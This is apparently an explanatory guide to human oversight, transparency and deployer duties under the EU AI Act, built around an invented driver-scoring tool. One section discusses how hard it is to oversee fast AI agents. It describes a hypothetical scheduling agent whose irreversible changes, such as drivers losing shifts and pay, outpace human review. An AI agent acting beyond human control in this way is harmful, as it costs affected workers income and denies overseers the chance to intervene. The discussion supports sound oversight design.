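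The scoring tool could have the reviewer watch a clip and record what the driver was doing, and only then display the software's label. The provider could also mix in clips with known answers and tell reviewers how often they were wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) similarly suggests mechanisms that reveal disagreement between an operator's judgement and independent benchmarks. The logs could also help, because a reviewer who has upheld 500 flags in a row at four seconds each is probably no longer looking at the clips.

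A provider can overcorrect for over-reliance. If the interface leads managers to distrust every flag, they will also dismiss the ones that show a driver texting. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may give providers an incentive to encourage overcorrection, since it mentions only over-reliance. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would be harmed.

### Interpreting the output

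The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools and methods. To interpret a score of 62 in an orange box, the manager needs to know which flags lowered it, how certain each one was, and whether 62 is unusual for a driver on that route.

Accuracy figures are easy to misread because most glances are harmless. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 glances in a shift, of which 10 are at a phone. The detector flags 9 of these 10, but it also flags 2% of the 990 harmless glances, or about 20. The manager receives about 29 flags, of which only 9, or 31%, are correct. A manager who has read that the detector is "98% accurate" would probably assume that nearly all the flags are correct.

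The confidence display should therefore show the manager how likely a flag is to be right. If the tool shows 80%, about 80 out of 100 such flags should be correct in conditions like the haulier's. Many systems can output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but lacks this property. A provider that displayed such a number without checking it would make the output harder to interpret.

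### Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output

The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a manager might choose not to use the system for a driver whose eye condition makes the detector unreliable, or might delete a flag after watching the clip.

Reversal is hard to build because other software may already have used the output. If the payroll system copies the scores every Friday, a correction made on Monday may change the score on the manager's screen without restoring the lost bonus. A reversal has to reach every score, ranking and connected system that used the flag. Rejecting a flag should also be easy. If upholding one takes one click while rejecting it requires a form and a supervisor's signature, a busy reviewer will uphold too many flags.

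The delay before the manager sees a score gives the reviewer time to act. The provider could build it as what Baum and Laux call a "gate", which holds each score until the reviewer approves it, or as a "switch", which releases the score automatically after three days unless the reviewer objects. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging the case is not overseeing anything, so a gate is not necessarily safer. To change an individual decision, the reviewer must be able to act before the output takes effect. The three-day window allows this, and it could work better than a gate if it left the reviewer time to concentrate on doubtful cases.

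Baum and Laux also see a conflict when one person both operates a process and oversees it, because that person may lack critical distance. A provider can make these roles easier to separate by offering a reviewer account independent of the manager's. If a small haulier has only one person for both jobs, someone outside the daily process could occasionally review the overall pattern.

### Stopping in a safe state

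The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must halt "in a safe state", meaning that stopping it must not create a new danger.

Switching off some systems can be dangerous. For example, a medical ventilator may use AI to continually adjust the air supply. If a doctor sees that the adjustments are wrong and presses a stop button that cuts the power, the patient stops receiving air. A safe stop would disable the AI, continue ventilation at fixed settings, sound an alarm and give the doctor manual control. The provider has to design this fallback in advance because the doctor will have no time to devise one.

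The scoring tool's safe state also needs some thought, even though the tool looks harmless by comparison. If the same camera triggers an alarm to wake drowsy drivers, suspending the scores must not turn off the alarm. The provider also has to decide how other software should handle missing scores. If dispatch software reads a missing score as zero, the affected drivers will get the worst routes until someone notices. It would be safer to mark the score as unavailable and prevent connected systems from using it. A stop button might also close only the manager's app while the vendor's servers keep scoring drivers.

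### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a railway station against a watchlist. The check affects the deployer but also binds the provider, whose oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action or decision based on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

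The provider could lock the match until two people have confirmed it from different accounts, and hide the first person's answer from the second, because an officer who sees a colleague's confirmation beside the photograph is not making a separate check. Those checking must have the necessary competence, training and authority, so two junior employees who cannot refuse a match would not satisfy Article 14(5). According to recital 73, it may be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically.

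The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. One member state could waive the requirement for its police while another kept it, so a provider that sells to both may need to make the two-person check configurable. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so even where one officer is enough, that officer must be able to understand the match and reject it.

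### A system that people can oversee, or oversight that works?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 14 requires only a product that people are able to oversee, or also requires that the oversight succeed. Under the first reading, a provider complies even if its customers oversee the product badly.

Much of the wording supports the narrower duty. Systems must be designed so that people "can" oversee them, overseers must be "enabled" to do five things, and oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise argues that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. Paragraph 5 strengthens the argument because lawmakers used "ensure" there when they wanted a specific result.

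A provider can influence the interface and the instructions, but it cannot control how tired the overseer is. This matters because, according to the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier summarise, automation bias depends on the interface but also on tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, accountability and the social environment. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports Enqvist's similar point that the results of oversight vary with the process, the person and the moment chosen, and that its design should also take account of the overseer's mandate and working conditions.

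The word "effectively" supports the opposite reading. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must care whether overseers actually become aware of their automation bias, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard and the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures achieved their goal. They even suggest that the occurrence of such bias could be evidence of a breach. Baum and Laux also read "effectively overseen" as requiring that someone systematically prepared for the role has a real capacity to monitor and intervene, although their main aim is a general taxonomy rather than an interpretation of the Act.

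Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, the policy brief *Human oversight done right* urged them to revise Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to assess algorithmic recommendations, and to require empirical tests of whether oversight was suitable. The final Article 14 does not explicitly require such tests.

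A duty to achieve success would be hard to apply, however, because people may disagree about what counts as success. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that a minority group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the best-performing group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the employer invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold, but with so few applicants the overseer may reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law might lead to another answer. Automation bias is also hard to prove, since a single decision rarely shows it.

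The best reading lies between the two positions. Article 9 requires testing that ensures compliance with all the requirements in the section, including Article 14. The provider should therefore have to show that suitable people, working in the conditions it specifies, can find and correct the errors that matter. A camera vendor could ask fleet managers to review clips that include known errors. If they missed most of the errors, the product would fail, even if it had every button on the list. But if a haulier gave a trained reviewer ten seconds per clip when the vendor had specified two minutes, the vendor would not be at fault. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods of proof ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments.

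### When there is no time to intervene

All of this assumes that a person has time to act. Gardhouse and colleagues object that people often have no time to intervene with AI agents, systems that pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. Agents may work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. In the view of Gardhouse and colleagues, paragraph 4 rests on the naive assumption that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. If certain events trigger an emergency stop, someone must specify those events in advance, which is difficult if the agent operates in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state, and an agent may already have done something irreversible.

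Suppose a haulier uses an agent that reads the distraction scores, swaps shifts, books training courses and writes to drivers, making several hundred changes a night. A dispatcher who approves every change is doing the agent's job, but one who only reads a weekly summary may not discover that a driver has lost three shifts until the driver has already lost the pay. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing patterns afterwards is too coarse to prevent some harms.

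Baum and colleagues propose moving part of the oversight to before the agent acts. A person sets the rules and values the agent must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. Afterwards, the person inspects the record and revises these limits. The dispatcher might forbid the agent to change anyone's pay, limit the number of shifts a driver can lose in a week, and require it to hand over any case in which a driver has complained. People would still intervene in real time, at the points the limits specify.

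In an example from Baum and Laux, emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. They count this as corrective involvement, rather than design, only if the person can observe how the system behaves and revise the setting.

This approach fits much of Article 14. Baum and colleagues argue that records the overseer can check against the limits help them monitor the agent, and that limits written as understandable reasons help them interpret its output. They also argue that being able to revise the limits, together with external safeguards that trigger a handover, helps the overseer override and stop the agent. Recital 73 supports the approach too, since it calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. But Baum and colleagues' mapping to Article 14 omits automation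 bias, and a dispatcher who reads hundreds of orderly log entries each morning could easily start to accept them all. Article 14 also requires oversight while the system is in use, so limits set beforehand would not be enough without a working way to intervene.

It is also unclear how the duties would be split between provider and deployer. Baum and colleagues suggest that the deployer could be responsible for setting the limits, while the provider would have to build an agent that can accept and follow them. They leave open whether a deployer's limits could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider under Article 25.

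Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented limits and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. Their proposal is philosophical and has not been tested, and they think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not meet its conditions. They conclude that if oversight set in advance is necessary and current systems cannot support it, companies should defer such high-risk deployments until the systems can. Article 14 supports this conclusion. Its words "as appropriate and proportionate" adjust what overseers need to be able to do, but they do not exempt a high-risk system from effective oversight just because it is too fast for people to follow.

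## What must the instructions for use and the technical documentation say?

The provider must also describe these controls in two documents. The instructions for use go to the deployer, who needs them to run the system. The technical documentation goes to national authorities and notified bodies, which use it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A haulier receives the instructions with its cab cameras, but Article 13 does not entitle it to the technical documentation.

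The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes that the instructions for use and the technical documentation need the same kind of information for different audiences. It suggests drawing both from structured records such as model cards, which are short standard summaries of a model. This keeps the figures consistent, but a vendor shouldn't copy the text from one document to the other, because most depot managers, unlike auditors, can't work with a figure like "F1 = 0.46", a measure that combines missed and false detections.

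### The twelve items in Article 13(3)

Article 13(3), in the European Commission's edition, lists twelve items that the instructions must contain "at least". Six have a qualifier such as "where applicable" or "when appropriate": explanation features, performance for particular groups, input data, help with interpreting output, planned changes and logs. The other six, including the human oversight measures, always apply.

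The entries below show how the vendor of a fleet scoring tool might cover each item. They are invented, including all the figures. They assume that the tool examines each minute of driving and either flags it as distracted or does not.

| Item in Article 13(3) | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Provider's identity and contact details | Example Cab Systems GmbH, Linz, with a phone number and email address for questions and faults |
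| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Weekly distraction scores for employed lorry drivers, to support coaching, bonuses and warnings |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In road tests, the tool flagged 90 of every 100 distracted minutes and wrongly flagged 2 of every 100 others. Expect more wrong flags in low sun. Install security updates within a week, because an intruder could alter scores. |
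| (b)(iii) Risks, including foreseeable misuse | Do not rank drivers by score to decide who loses their job. Small differences are mostly chance. |
| (b)(iv) Features that help explain the output | Each flag opens a six-second clip and the tool's label, such as "phone" or "eyes off road". |
| (b)(v) Performance for particular groups | For drivers in tinted glasses, the tool wrongly flags 4 of every 100 undistracted minutes, against about 2 for other drivers. |
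| (b)(vi) Input data | The camera must see both eyes. We tested the tool on 310 drivers, only 12 of them over 60. |
| (b)(vii) Interpreting the output | The score is 100 minus the number of flags per 2,000 minutes of driving, and never falls below 0. A driver who is never distracted will score about 60. |
| (c) Planned changes | An update in March 2029 will add support for night-vision cameras. In our tests, it cut wrong flags at night from 3 to 2 per 100 undistracted minutes. |
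| (d) Human oversight measures | See "Checking flags before you act on a score". |
| (e) Resources, lifetime and maintenance | Needs a 4G connection. Clean the lens weekly and recalibrate the camera after replacing a windscreen. We will supply updates until December 2034. |
| (f) Logs | The log lists each flag, the software version, the reviewer's decision and the time spent on it. Export it monthly under "Reports". |

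The accuracy entry also meets a separate duty under Article 15(3), which requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Under Article 13, the provider must add any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels, which is why the entry mentions low sun. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the information on risks to deployer actions that might influence the system's performance. For a cab camera, this could include mounting it too low to see the driver's eyes.

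The Act requires the provider to include the tool's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", but leaving it out would be hard to defend for a tool that scores people, especially if the provider's own tests had found a difference between groups. If the provider hadn't looked for a difference, it should state that in the entry, because a haulier will otherwise assume that the tool works equally well for everyone.

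The item on planned changes covers only changes that the provider had already decided on by the initial conformity assessment. In a non-binding guide to Article 13, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reads it more broadly, as a duty to inform the deployer of changes the provider makes to the system. The broader reading doesn't fit the wording, but the practical difference is small because Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be correct. If an unplanned update changes the rate of false flags, the figure in the instructions is no longer correct.

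AESIA also suggests an outline for the instructions. It covers contact details, the purpose, the intended uses, the uses the provider advises against, performance, biases, possible attacks, data, logs and updates. The outline has no heading for human oversight, so a provider that adopted it would have to add one.

The provider can write some entries only if it has designed the system with them in mind. Article 13(1) requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. AESIA advises choosing the simplest model that reaches the necessary accuracy. In its two worked examples, a system for granting family aid and an insulin pump, it prefers decision trees and linear regression to neural networks. A camera that has to recognise where a driver is looking will probably need a neural network, but the vendor can still turn the flags into a score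 by simple subtraction, as in the table, so that any manager can follow the calculation.

### Why "98% accurate" would mislead

The invented accuracy entry gives the detector's sensitivity, the share of distracted minutes it flags (90%), and its specificity, the share of undistracted minutes it leaves unflagged (98%). A manager needs a different figure, the share of flags that are correct. As the small example in the previous section showed, this share can be far below the headline number. The instructions should let a manager calculate this share for a whole fleet.

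Suppose 50 drivers each drive 2,000 minutes in a week, which makes 100,000 minutes, and that they are truly distracted in 1% of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not distracted | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The tool catches 900 of the 1,000 distracted minutes. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000 minutes, which is 1,980. So 900 of its 2,880 flags, or 31%, are right.

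In general, if *p* is the share of minutes in which drivers are distracted, the share of correct flags is:

$$\frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})}$$

The result depends heavily on *p*, which varies between fleets and isn't under the vendor's control. If drivers are distracted 5% of the time, 70% of the flags are right, but at 0.2% only 8% are. Careful fleets therefore get the least reliable flags. A vendor that quotes a single figure should say what rate of distraction it assumed.

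A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as "98% accurate". Its specificity is 98%, and it classifies 97,920 of the 100,000 minutes correctly, which also rounds to 98%. But a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99,000 minutes correctly and could claim 99%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool detects something rare. Recital 74 urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals are not binding, but "98% accurate" with no further explanation seems to be the kind of statement this one is meant to discourage.

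The false flags matter even more for individual scores. A driver who is never distracted gets about 40 of them in 2,000 minutes and scores 60. A driver who is distracted 1% of the time gets about 18 correct flags and 40 false ones, and scores 42. False flags account for most of the second driver's lost points. A careful driver in tinted glasses, at 4 wrong flags per 100 minutes, gets about 80 and scores 20, well below the distracted driver. A manager who had read only that the tool was "98% accurate" would warn the careful driver instead of the distracted one.

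### Concise, complete, correct and clear

Article 13(2) sets the quality test. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and also relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers.

Under Recital 72, the information should suit the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers. A vendor that sells to hauliers with a dozen lorries and no data analyst has to write for them, and the word "specificity" probably won't do without an explanation. The recital also recommends illustrative examples where appropriate, for instance of limitations and of intended and precluded uses. The instructions must be in a language that the target deployers can easily understand, as determined by the member state, so a vendor that sells across the EU should budget for translation.

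It is hard to make instructions both "concise" and "complete". The Act allows a digital format, which helps because the vendor can put what a reviewer needs on one page and link to the test results. But the vendor has to choose carefully what to leave for the linked page. If the 98% figure is on the first page and the 31% figure is on the linked page, the instructions are complete but hardly clear.

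Security raises a similar conflict. AESIA advises care with information that could confuse users, help attackers or reveal private data, but the provider must disclose known circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. A sensible way to do both is to describe the effect and the remedy but not the method of attack. In the invented entry above, the haulier learns that an intruder could alter scores and that it should install updates within a week, but not how the intruder would alter them.

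AESIA also points out that providers can generate much of this information automatically, which keeps it in line with the software. This is a good way to keep the figures correct after each update, but it doesn't make them comprehensible, so someone still has to check whether a depot manager can use them.

It is hard to be more specific than this for all high-risk systems. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper on Articles 13 and 15, identifies the Act's broad scope as a central challenge because high-risk systems use many techniques for very different purposes. The level of detail that suits a radiologist, for example, would overwhelm a dispatcher.

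### How to word an oversight instruction

The oversight entry is the easiest one to fill with words that mean nothing. A vendor might write this (both examples are invented):

> The customer is responsible for appropriate human oversight and should verify all results before relying on them.

This sentence doesn't say who should check the results, when, against what, or what to do about a wrong one. Compare it with the following:

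> Before a score leads to a warning or a lost bonus, a trained reviewer who does not manage the driver must check every flag behind it. Watch the clip and record what the driver was doing before you open the tool's label. Allow two minutes per clip. Reject the flag if the clip shows a mirror check or you cannot tell. In a typical fleet, expect to reject about two in three flags. If you reject far fewer, ask a colleague to recheck 20 of those you accepted. If you reject more than 85 in 100 flags from one camera model, select "Suspend scoring" and call us. The drowsiness alarm will stay on.

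The longer version gives the reviewer something to do for each of the five abilities in Article 14(4). The expected rejection rate helps the reviewer monitor the system and notice automation bias, since a reviewer who accepts nearly everything can see that something is wrong. The rule for unclear clips helps the reviewer interpret the output, the reject option lets them override it, and "Suspend scoring" lets them stop the system in a safe state.

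A tired reviewer who knows the expected rate might reject two flags out of three without looking. The figure is also wrong for a fleet whose drivers are distracted much more or much less than 1% of the time. The vendor could reduce this problem by giving a range, or by having the software estimate the rate for each fleet from flags that two people have checked.

The two-minute figure is also useful to a buyer. Reviewing a driver with 58 flags takes nearly two hours, which is reasonable before a formal warning. But if a haulier ties a weekly bonus to the score for all 50 drivers, checking the 2,880 flags takes 96 hours a week. Recital 72 says the instructions should help deployers choose the right system for their obligations. A haulier that sees the figure before signing might buy a better detector, or pay the bonus for something else.

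### What the technical documentation adds

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum content. For a product covered by a Section A law, such as a medical device, the provider draws up a single file that also contains what that law requires.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the instructions for use as part of the technical documentation, so an authority can compare what the provider told its customers with what the provider knew. Much of the other required content is not in the instructions. The provider must explain its main design choices and assumptions, any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, how it developed and tested the system, and how it will monitor performance after sale. The person responsible must sign and date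 the test reports.

The instructions for use need only describe the human oversight measures. The technical documentation must also contain an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed", including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output (Annex IV, point 2(e)). The provider therefore has to show how it worked out what the overseer would need. Under point 3, the provider must set out the measures again alongside the system's limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes, which makes it easier to check whether each serious risk has a matching measure.

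An inadequate assessment would repeat the text of Article 14 and add that the tool has a stop button. A useful one might read as follows (also invented):

> The risk is that a reviewer accepts a false flag because the tool's label looks convincing. To compare two options, 24 fleet managers each reviewed 100 clips, of which 69 were false flags. Those who saw the label first rejected 38 of the 69 on average, while those who recorded their own view first rejected 60. The label therefore stays hidden until the reviewer has recorded a view. Some risk remains, because reviewers who recorded their view first still accepted 9 of the 69 false flags on average, so the instructions require the driver to see the clips before any warning.

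Annex IV does not explicitly require an experiment like this, but point 2(g) covers the metrics the provider used to measure accuracy and compliance with the other requirements, including human oversight. A provider with no metric for human oversight would have to rely on argument alone to show that it complies.

Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. If the vendor of the scoring tool reported overall accuracy, it would have to explain here why it chose that metric even though a tool that never flags anyone would score higher on it.

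Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of guiding questions for developers. The list can help a provider find missing evidence. The researchers have not yet evaluated it quantitatively, so it is too early to say whether it leads to better documentation.

AESIA goes beyond what the Act requires when it lists 32 documents that its transparency measures could produce and assigns many of them, such as reports on the system's metrics during operation, to the deployer. These might help a large public body, but Article 11 does not require the deployer to produce them, and a small haulier should not read the list as a set of legal duties.

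### Ten years, and a shorter form for smaller firms

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after it placed the system on the market or put it into service. The same applies to its quality management documents, its EU declaration of conformity and, where a notified body took part, that body's decisions and the changes it approved. The provider of a scoring tool placed on the market in January 2028 must therefore keep these documents until January 2038, probably long after the tool's cameras have been scrapped. Member states must decide how the documents remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes.

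Article 18 doesn't say how to store the file. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Guides to Support Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act*, AESIA, in its separate guide to the technical documentation, expects technical measures that rule out any risk of loss and suggests a document management system or an equivalent.

Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may provide simplified technical documentation. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 11 requires the Commission to establish a form for the simplified documentation. Firms that choose this option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

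The simplification covers only the technical documentation. A ten-person start-up that sells a scoring tool must give its customers the same instructions under Article 13 as a large manufacturer. This makes sense, because the drivers face the same risk of a false flag whichever company made the tool.

### Can readers find what they need?

All of this assumes that the deployer's staff will open the instructions, find the right page and understand it. In *Transparency in Healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the second step by testing whether people could tell where in the instructions an answer would be. They knew of no earlier study that had tested the structure in Article 13.

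They turned the twelve items into a simplified table of contents and surveyed 812 people online: managers, health professionals, IT workers, and patients with a chronic illness. Each person saw two of 24 questions that users of medical AI might ask, chose the section most likely to contain the answer, and rated their confidence. Between 63 and 70 people answered each question.

Participants largely agreed on where to look for some answers. When asked where to find out whether a person oversees the device, 71% chose the section on human control. But for 14 of the 24 questions (16 according to Spagnolli and colleagues), fewer than half of the participants chose the same section. One of these questions was about patients for whom the device is not recommended. For that question, 44% chose the section on performance for specific groups, 21% the one on risks and 13% the one on intended purpose.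 A manager who wants to know whether the scoring tool works for a driver with an eye condition could have the same trouble finding the right section.

Participants often didn't notice that they were guessing. When asked where to look for insurance cover, only 29% chose the most popular section, yet average confidence was 4.38 out of 5, the highest for any question. A reader who confidently opens the wrong section may conclude that the information isn't there.

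Participants also had trouble with some words in the headings. They could mark any they found obscure, and 203 of them, a quarter, marked "resilience". "Computational" received 144 marks.

The study showed participants headings with no text behind them, so it did not test whether they would have understood the instructions. The researchers also paid them to look, so the study did not show whether a busy manager would look at all. The managers did not necessarily work in hospitals, and Article 13 is written for deployers, which patients usually are not. The results still suggest that a provider shouldn't copy the order of Article 13(3) in its table of contents.

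Spagnolli and colleagues recommend adding a layer that guides readers from their questions to the right section, with a different route for each role, and testing it on users. For the scoring tool, the reviewer's page could start with "Is this flag right?" and the manager's page with "May I use this score for a warning?" The vendor could then ask ten fleet managers to find the answers to five questions, and rewrite any answer that most of them missed. This would take perhaps a day, and the vendor could include the results in the technical documentation.

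### Do instructions shift responsibility to the user?

One objection is that better instructions mainly protect the provider. The more precisely the provider describes how to check a flag, the easier it is to blame the haulier when a driver loses a bonus over a false one, particularly as the haulier, as deployer, must follow the instructions. In the survey by Spagnolli and colleagues, 38% of participants looked in the section on human control to find out who is liable for a mistake, and only the section on risks drew more. Many people evidently connect oversight with blame, although Article 13(3) doesn't require the provider to address liability.

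Legally, an instruction does not replace the design measures that Articles 13(1) and 14(1) require. If the scoring tool shows no clips, the reviewer can't follow an instruction to "check every flag", and the vendor has breached Article 14 however well written the manual is.

The reply is weaker when the design makes oversight possible but very time-consuming. The scoring tool has clips, a reject option and a way to suspend scoring, so a careful reviewer can correct its errors. But it also produces 1,980 false flags a week in a fleet of 50, and the vendor has left the haulier to find them, which takes two minutes each. Article 14(3) sets no limit on how many hours the deployer's measures may take.

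Under the order of preference in Article 9, a vendor that could halve the false flags with a better camera should do that first. Annex IV also requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed, so the vendor has to state in writing what it thinks reviewers can manage. If it assumed 96 hours of checking a week but sold the tool to hauliers with one part-time safety officer, its own technical documentation would be the best evidence against it.

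## What must the organisation that uses the system do?

Only the haulier can give someone the hours of checking that a vendor works out its scoring tool needs. Article 26 contains the duty to do so and most of the deployer's other duties. The Omnibus did not change the article's text but required the Commission to issue guidelines on it, which could eventually settle some of the open points below.

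Some hauliers with scoring tools will not have these duties. The transitional rule for older models covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers, so McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) tells employers that the rule can exempt systems they already use. Even a haulier that installs an exempt model in 2029 may have no duties under Article 26, so a buyer who wants a tool that meets the Act should ask when the vendor sold the first unit of that model.

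### Before the cameras go live

Article 26(1) requires the haulier to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). It should therefore read them before it signs. If the instructions require a reviewer to check every flag before a manager sends a warning, the haulier could block managers from seeing unreviewed scores (a technical measure) and forbid them to send warnings without the reviewer's signature (an organisational measure).

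Before it starts using the tool, the haulier must also tell its drivers and their representatives that the drivers will be subject to it. The Act requires the haulier to inform drivers but does not give them a veto. Article 2(11), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better, and these may require the employer to consult or negotiate.

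Article 26(11) separately requires the organisation to inform people if an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This includes people who may not count as workers, such as self-employed drivers. One well-written notice could probably satisfy both duties.

Data protection law may also require an impact assessment. If it does, the haulier must use the information in the vendor's instructions to carry it out. For example, it could use the error rate for drivers in tinted glasses to assess whether the tool treats them unfairly.

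### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, as well as deployers of certain other systems, such as those that banks and insurers use to assess customers.

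A haulier that carries goods for supermarkets does not have to make this assessment, but a city's bus company that scores its drivers with the same tool probably does. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of areas in which private companies provide public services. Because these are only examples, a private bus operator would be unwise to assume it is exempt just because transport is not listed.

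The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the human oversight measures "according to the instructions for use", and what it will do if a risk materialises, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. A useful description of the bus company's oversight would name the reviewer's post, the hours set aside each week and the decisions the reviewer can reverse. A page copied from the vendor's manual could meet the oversight requirement, but badly. The company must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something changes, such as a halving of the reviewer's hours.

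The Omnibus lets deployers refer to, or copy from, their data protection impact assessment where it overlaps with their fundamental rights impact assessment. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about how a reviewer will check flags.

### What "authority" requires

Article 26(2) requires the haulier to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these words, but the best guide is Article 14(4), which lists what an overseer must be able to do. If the reviewer can't reject a flag in practice, the haulier has not given her the necessary authority.

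Competence and training are the easier requirements to meet. A former driver will recognise a mirror check immediately, but may still need training to understand why most of the tool's flags are wrong.

Time arguably belongs under "support", but a reviewer can make little use of her authority without it. Suppose the managers want to warn five drivers a week, each with 58 flags. At two minutes per clip, as in the invented instructions, the reviewer needs almost ten hours to check all 290 flags. If the haulier gives her one hour, she has about 12 seconds per clip and can do little more than click "accept", even though her job title and access rights are the same.

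She must also be free to disagree without being punished. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. Article 26 contains no such rule for overseers. An overseer who expects a bad appraisal for blocking warnings still lacks the authority that Article 26(2) requires, so the haulier has to provide this protection itself. It could have the reviewer report to someone other than the manager whose warnings she checks, and keep the number of flags she upholds out of her appraisal.

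The reviewer needs the power to reverse consequences outside the software, including by having a warning letter withdrawn and a lost bonus paid. She can also make mistakes, such as rejecting a flag when the clip shows a driver texting, so it makes sense to let a director overrule her, provided that the director watches the clip and records a reason.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The haulier can therefore use one full-time reviewer or three part-time ones, or pay another company to review the clips. Paragraph 3 can hardly be read as allowing the haulier to skip the review, because it concerns how the deployer implements the measures, and paragraph 1 still requires the deployer to follow the instructions. It is less clear whether the haulier may depart from a detail such as the two minutes per clip.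 A sensible reading would allow this if the haulier could show that its reviewers find as many errors in less time.

### AI literacy for the other staff

Other people besides the reviewer need to understand the tool. A manager who reads a score of 42 as proof of bad driving will press the reviewer to uphold it. The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, covers the staff of all providers and deployers and anyone else who operates AI systems on their behalf, whether or not the system is high-risk.

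The Omnibus weakened this duty. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development, as White & Case explain. Under the new text, they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union's main justification for the change is the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

The change did not lower the standard for overseers. An hour-long online course for everyone at the depot might satisfy Article 4, but if the reviewer still can't tell what a flag means, the haulier will be in breach of Article 26(2) once that provision applies.

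### Running the tool

To the extent that the haulier controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Its mechanics mount the cameras and its dispatchers record who is driving, so it controls some of the input even though it did not train the detector. If two drivers swap lorries and nobody updates the roster, each gets the other's score. If a driver was scored only on night shifts, when the tool makes more mistakes, the haulier should not compare that score with a day driver's.

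The haulier must also monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. Article 26(5) sets out what it must do when something goes wrong:

- If it has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and serious injuries, but also breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

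The duty to suspend use depends on whether the system poses a risk when the deployer follows the instructions. If drivers receive unfair warnings because managers skip the review, the haulier is already in breach of Article 26(1) and must restore the review. If the warnings are still unfair after a proper review, the fault probably lies in the tool or its instructions, and the haulier must stop using the tool.

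The haulier must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a warning stays on a driver's file for a year, the logs behind it should probably be kept for as long, so that the driver can challenge it. The duty covers only logs under the haulier's control. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the haulier needs a contractual right to export them.

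### A driver complains

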